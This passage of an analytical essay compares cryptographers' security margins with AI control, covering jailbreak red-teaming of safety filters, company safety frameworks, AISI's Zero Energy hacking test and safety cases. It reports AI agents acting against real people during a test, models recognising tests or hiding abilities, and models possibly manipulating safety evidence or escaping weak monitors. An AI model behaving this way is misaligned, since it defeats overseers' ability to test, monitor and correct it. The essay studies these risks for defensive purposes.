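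A quantum computer would break the elliptic curve in that pairing, so the curve protects the connection only if someone breaks the lattice system with an ordinary computer before quantum computers can break the curve. If Valsorda is right about the 256-bit curves, even that protection may not last long. CIRG therefore encourages hybrids of systems with different mathematical foundations. Combining ML-KEM with HQC or Classic McEliece would give two defences against a quantum computer, but would take many more bytes.

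Government agencies disagree about hybrids. The French and German agencies recommend them while post-quantum systems are still new. The NSA doesn't require them and argues that a second system makes products more complicated and so more prone to error. Software mistakes do cause more breaches than mathematical attacks do. But for key exchange the French and German advice looks better, because researchers broke both SIKE and Rainbow within the same year, and most browsers and large websites already run hybrids without trouble.

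A backup standard would let users switch if structured lattices failed. NIST chose HQC for this in March 2025, but it was still unfinished in December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). HQC is also a less independent backup than it seems, because its codes use the same kind of shifted rows as ML-KEM's lattices to keep the keys short. Even so, an attack on one wouldn't automatically carry over to the other. Classic McEliece avoids shifted rows and descends from a system published in 1978, but its public keys are hundreds of times as long as ML-KEM's.

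Aaronson says he used to ask why NIST didn't accept larger keys in return for less structure, and never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The reason was mostly speed and size. Bernstein thinks designers exaggerate the burden of larger, slower systems. In one study that raised concerns about slow post-quantum signatures, a 100-megabit connection could have carried four of the largest keys and four signatures in 20 milliseconds. The median web page, for comparison, is over two megabytes. At the same connection speed, a category 5 exchange with FrodoKEM would take about 3.5 milliseconds. Few people would notice that while loading a page, but it would be a burden for a battery-powered sensor or a server that handles millions of short connections. Some older network equipment also failed when ML-KEM made a browser's opening message too long for one packet. Those are reasons to offer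 the compact system as one option, and CIRG wants NIST to standardise more varied designs even if that means losing some efficiency.

Cryptographic agility, the ability to switch algorithms later, makes all of this easier, but it can't protect traffic that has already been recorded. For long-lived secrets, choosing a hybrid today therefore matters more. Agility also doesn't help a device that can't change how it checks its updates. The maker of such a device can use SLH-DSA, which should stay secure as long as its hash function does, though its shortest signatures take 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA.

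## What the same approach would ask of AI control

AI control means monitoring, access limits and review meant to keep an AI system safe to use even if it works against its operators. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to strengthen its own controls after AI agents took action against real people in a small number of runs of a hacking test. AISI had given the agents internet access because real attackers would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened the limits on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. AI companies also control the models their own staff use. OpenAI monitors the full record of what its agents do, including their written reasoning, and requires a model to pass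 a check for unwanted behaviour before anyone in the company can use it.

Anyone who sets up such controls faces the cryptographer's problem, since the safeguards may have to hold against a model far more capable than any available for testing. Cryptographers can put a number on their margin because they have:

- a unit for the attacker's effort, the basic operation
- a defence whose cost grows far more slowly than the attacker's
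- forecasts of how strong attackers will become
- a public record of failed attacks
- a plan for replacing a system before it fails

AI developers have no accepted unit for measuring an attacker's effort, and they cannot rely on attacks taking more effort than defense. Their forecasts, attack records and replacement plans are all at an early stage.

### Measuring an attack on an AI safeguard

An hour of skilled work is the nearest thing to a unit of attack effort. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack filters meant to stop its models from helping with chemical weapons. It estimated that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying, and four of them got through all eight stages, or roughly one success per 900 hours.

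But the cost of those hours depends on the attacker's tools. Anthropic also pays outsiders bug bounties for finding ways past its filters. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated attacker that met its goal of matching or exceeding hundreds of bounty hunters combined. Once software can do the work, 900 hours of human effort is a poor guide to what an attack costs. Coding agents also saved skilled labour in the RSA records, but cryptographers could still calculate RSA's margin in operations.

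Companies more often report percentages. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's restrictions. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the disallowed requests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If every request had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average against Astra and 2.4 against Sol, equivalent to 3.6 and 1.3 bits of security. These estimates would not hold in practice, because someone with a new method might succeed nearly every time, while OpenAI can notice and restrict an account that keeps trying.

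Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the seven-round AES attack, has spent much of his career breaking defences for machine-learning systems. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), he and Javier Rando, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr argue that even recognising a successful attack has become harder. The field used to concentrate on image recognition, where an attacker could change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount and succeeded if the software mislabelled the picture, so anyone could check a claimed attack. With a language model, someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and there is no agreed limit on what the attacker may write. The four researchers warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

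### Whether the defender has a cost advantage

Even for image recognition, nobody has found a defence that adds as much security as a longer key does for so little extra computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues tested systems on a standard set of small pictures that ordinary software labels correctly almost every time. When an attacker could alter the pixels slightly, their best system was right 74 per cent of the time, three points better than the previous record. They also measured how this accuracy grew with system size and the amount of training data, and predicted that it would level off near 90 per cent however much computing the defender used.

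An AI agent's monitor has no built-in advantage either. An agent that does ten times as much work gives the monitor ten times as much to read. Difficult work can also take longer to check than to produce, as Claude's attack on seven-round AES did.

Some tasks favour the defender. A computer can easily check the claimed factors of an RSA number or a proof in Lean, however hard they were to find. Where such a check exists, a more capable model is no better at passing off a wrong answer. But most of the work companies give to agents, such as writing software or planning research, has no complete mechanical check.

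Access limits can also be easy to impose. Disconnecting a computer from the internet, for example, works whether or not a monitor notices anything wrong. But a model is less useful without internet access, which is why AISI had connected its agents.

### Thresholds and buffers in company policies

The closest AI equivalent to published guidance on key lengths is the safety frameworks that the large developers have written for themselves. These define capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared 12 company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that 9 covered how often to test and 8 gave conditions for halting development.

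Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has four thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April, uses "critical capability levels". OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the *Preparedness Framework* to new legal requirements and sets out risk tiers for four areas, including loss of control.

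| Company | Thresholds | Stated buffer | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; models in a position to commit serious sabotage; automated research | No number | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable or riskier models |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Early-warning tests, but no number | No fixed interval |
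| OpenAI | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | No number | Before releasing a new frontier model, and after changes that make a model much more capable |

The first versions were more precise. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It also wanted the tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could grow fourfold before its next test and still need 1.5 times as much to reach the threshold.

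This margin was thin, even if Anthropic could have measured it. A factor of six equals less than three bits of key length. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate that would use up the buffer in about ten months. If progress doubled in speed, which the policy treats as a sign of dramatic acceleration, the buffer would last about five.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques weren't "capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It replaced the number with informal estimates. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

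The other two companies dropped their numbers as well. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. In the second version, Google DeepMind (2025) still requires tests of how close a model is to a critical level, but without that schedule. The company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas in April 2026, according to an update to a post by Google DeepMind (2025). An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. OpenAI (2023) planned to retest whenever effective compute more than doubled, but its 2025 framework has no such rule.

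Giving up these numbers made sense because a buffer that nobody can measure gives false assurance. NIST also avoided a fixed number for its post-quantum categories, but it compares them with AES, so outsiders can dispute its decisions, as Bernstein did. AI companies have no comparable reference point that outsiders could use to dispute theirs.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less strict. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, separating its own plans from the standards it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer promises to meet those standards if its competitors don't, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones in the lead.

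Fortune (2025) reported a similar change at OpenAI. The company had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" one with suitable safeguards. The 2023 scores already took safeguards into account, so this change was smaller than it sounds. Fortune also reported that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, which does weaken the policy. A bank that uses a longer key is safer whatever its competitors do, but a company's AI safeguards protect the public much less if a rival releases the same capability without them.

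The companies have moved closer to cryptographers' practice in one respect, because they now sometimes act before a test proves that a model is dangerous. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met, based on what it expected from future models. The company did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Acting on a forecast leaves some time to prepare, as setting a retirement date for a cipher does.

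But a threshold is hard to plan around when its definition keeps changing. Anthropic revised the wording of this one in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The network that was supposed to last

AISI tested its expectations of how fast attackers improve when it built Zero Energy, a simulated company network for measuring how well AI models can hack. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, and it followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

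| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

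AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't mean that a criminal with a subscription can do the same to a real company, but it does show that experts who had studied these systems closely could not forecast their strength a few months ahead. Lenstra and Verheul's forecasts of hardware costs were off too, but a few extra bits of key could make up for the error, and nobody knows how to add an equivalent margin to a company network.

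A small improvement in ability can produce what looks like a sudden leap, from no successes to nothing but successes. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and the model must get every step right. A model that succeeds at each step 94 per cent of the time completes about 5 per cent of its attempts, while one that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time completes 95 per cent. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so this is only an illustration. Still, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found a difference about as large as the per-step one here on separate network-attack tasks, where Sol's average success was 94 per cent and Astra's was 100.

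AES is protected by the multiplication of probabilities over many rounds, but the same multiplication makes long attacks by AI harder to forecast. Cryptographers can see an attack advance from five rounds to six and then seven. A test that counts only complete break-ins misses this kind of partial progress, so it gives no early warning.

Task length is a smoother measure of AI progress. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR found in 2025 that the length of tasks AI models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This trend is exponential, like Moore's law, but nobody has a formula for using it to predict when a model will beat a particular safeguard.

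Even after a test, people can disagree about what a model has shown. OpenAI defines its Critical level partly by attacks on "hardened" systems. AISI thinks its result supports that rating for both Astra models, but Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both can be right because there is no measure of how hardened a network is. By contrast, cryptographers who disagree about the security of AES can compare the number of steps an attack needs.

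AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so safeguards are weakening while attackers improve.

### How much outsiders have attacked

Confidence in AES comes from 26 years of attempts to break one unchanging design, which anyone could download and study. AI safeguards are newer and mostly private. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an attack that failed on one model may work on the next. OpenAI partly makes up for this by testing new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. This protects against known attacks, but cryptographers set their margins to guard against attacks nobody has found yet.

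Defences that researchers have published in full have a discouraging record. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences for image recognition that a leading conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partly. Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 more. They chose those 13 to illustrate common mistakes, so the result doesn't show how often defences fail. But the designers of all 13 had tested their own work and thought it held up.

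The failures don't prove that defence is impossible. Nearly half of the systems in NIST's first post-quantum competition failed too, and the process still produced standards that have survived serious attack. But after years of work on image recognition, the best surviving defences still let through about a quarter of attacks on a simple task, while cryptographers have ciphers that nobody can break.

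### What AI developers can usefully borrow

Some of cryptographers' habits don't depend on having a unit of effort or on defence being easier than attack. One is assuming that the attacker knows the system. This suits AI particularly well because companies publish descriptions of their safeguards, and a model may have been trained on them. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. A safeguard that works only if the model has no information about it is therefore a poor one.

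In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues recommend the same rule for machine learning. They say a defence may rely on a secret only if, like a key, the secret is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Few AI safeguards contain such a secret. If someone learns how to defeat a model's training, the developer may need weeks or months to retrain it.

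Cryptographers' practice of inviting outsiders to attack their systems is also worth copying, and AI companies have started to. Bug bounties and tests by AISI or Irregular find faults that a developer's own staff may overlook or prefer not to see. Outside review has so far been narrower than in a cryptographic competition. Anthropic's policy guarantees external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. The trust that oversees the company can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it asks them to comment within 30 days, whereas the flaws in SIKE and Rainbow took years of open study to find.

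Retirement dates are rarer. Company frameworks mostly require new safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, so someone first has to agree that it has. NIST's retirement dates apply whether or not anyone has broken a system, so users can't delay replacing it until attacks become more convincing, as they did with MD5. A date would be harder to choose for an AI safeguard, because nobody can forecast attackers well enough. But that uncertainty is a reason to set an early date and extend it if the evidence supports it.

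Unlike the owners of old RADIUS equipment, an AI company can withdraw a model in minutes if it runs on the company's own computers, without persuading millions of people to replace anything. This doesn't work for models that anyone can download, and it doesn't undo harm already done.

Companies can also hold a model back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argued that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The company can still use its models internally during a pause on general release, and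 internal use is where AI control matters most.

Combining unlike safeguards is the most useful habit to borrow. If two monitors each miss one harmful act in a hundred and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in ten thousand. The second adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, and two models with similar training may well miss the same things, much as HQC and ML-KEM both rely on repeating rows. Anthropic's report describes a more varied set of measures, including isolated computing environments, automatic blocking, review of software changes and later analysis of the records. A fault in a monitoring model would not necessarily make the isolated environments less secure.

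### Models that recognise a test

When a cryptanalyst fails to break a cipher, the failure is real, but a model that does nothing harmful in a test may be unable to do harm, may have no inclination to, or may have recognised the test. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report that models may recognise tests more often and have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

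Even when tests are a fair sample of real use, it takes many of them to show that a safeguard rarely fails. If it holds in all of 3,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be about one in a thousand, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the tests are no longer a fair sample, and running more of the same kind doesn't fix that.

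AI control differs most from cryptography in that developers train the adversary they are guarding against, which partly works in their favour. Unlike a bank, which can't make the people who attack its ciphers honest, an AI company can try to train a model without harmful goals, examine its internals, and retrain it if something looks wrong. Control would then be a second line of defence that may never face a determined attack.

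AI developers face a difficulty that cryptographers don't. The same training that makes a model useful might also produce a fault and the ability to hide it. Developers also increasingly use their models to do safety work. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that people should then consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. Its August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A second opinion from a capable reader is useful, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude itself can be trusted.

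### Safety cases instead of a number

AI control has no unit for measuring an adversary's effort, so some researchers prefer a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already use them. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: the model can't cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it wouldn't try, or a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for its safety.

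Arguments that a model is unable to cause harm are the easiest to test, but they are also the first to stop holding. Sol's failures were good evidence that it couldn't break into a network like Zero Energy by itself, but they gave no assurance about Astra. As models improve, developers have to rely more on control and on the model's good behaviour, where the evidence is weaker.

Anthropic's August report bases its argument about misaligned models on eight main claims, most of them expressed in words instead of numbers. The company considers severe misalignment that is both widespread and unknown "very unlikely", and thinks catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If the first phrase means 2 per cent and the second means 60, the remaining risk is 0.8 per cent. If they mean 0.1 and 80 per cent, it is 0.02 per cent, forty times lower. Both readings are reasonable,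 so outsiders can't tell how much margin Anthropic believes it has. Numbers would still be judgements, but they would make the disagreement visible.

Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006, a year after its safety case was finished, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork and had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. Counting the years a cipher has gone unbroken can mislead in the same way.

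Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues similarly think safety cases could help companies and regulators, but they discuss what still has to happen before the cases can substantially inform decisions.

A good safety case, like a security reduction, replaces a vague belief that a system is safe with stated assumptions that other people can attack. Anyone can test the assumption behind Rabin's proof by trying to factor large numbers, but testing whether an Anthropic model is secretly misaligned requires access that only the company can give. The models may also have changed by the time the company publishes its next report.
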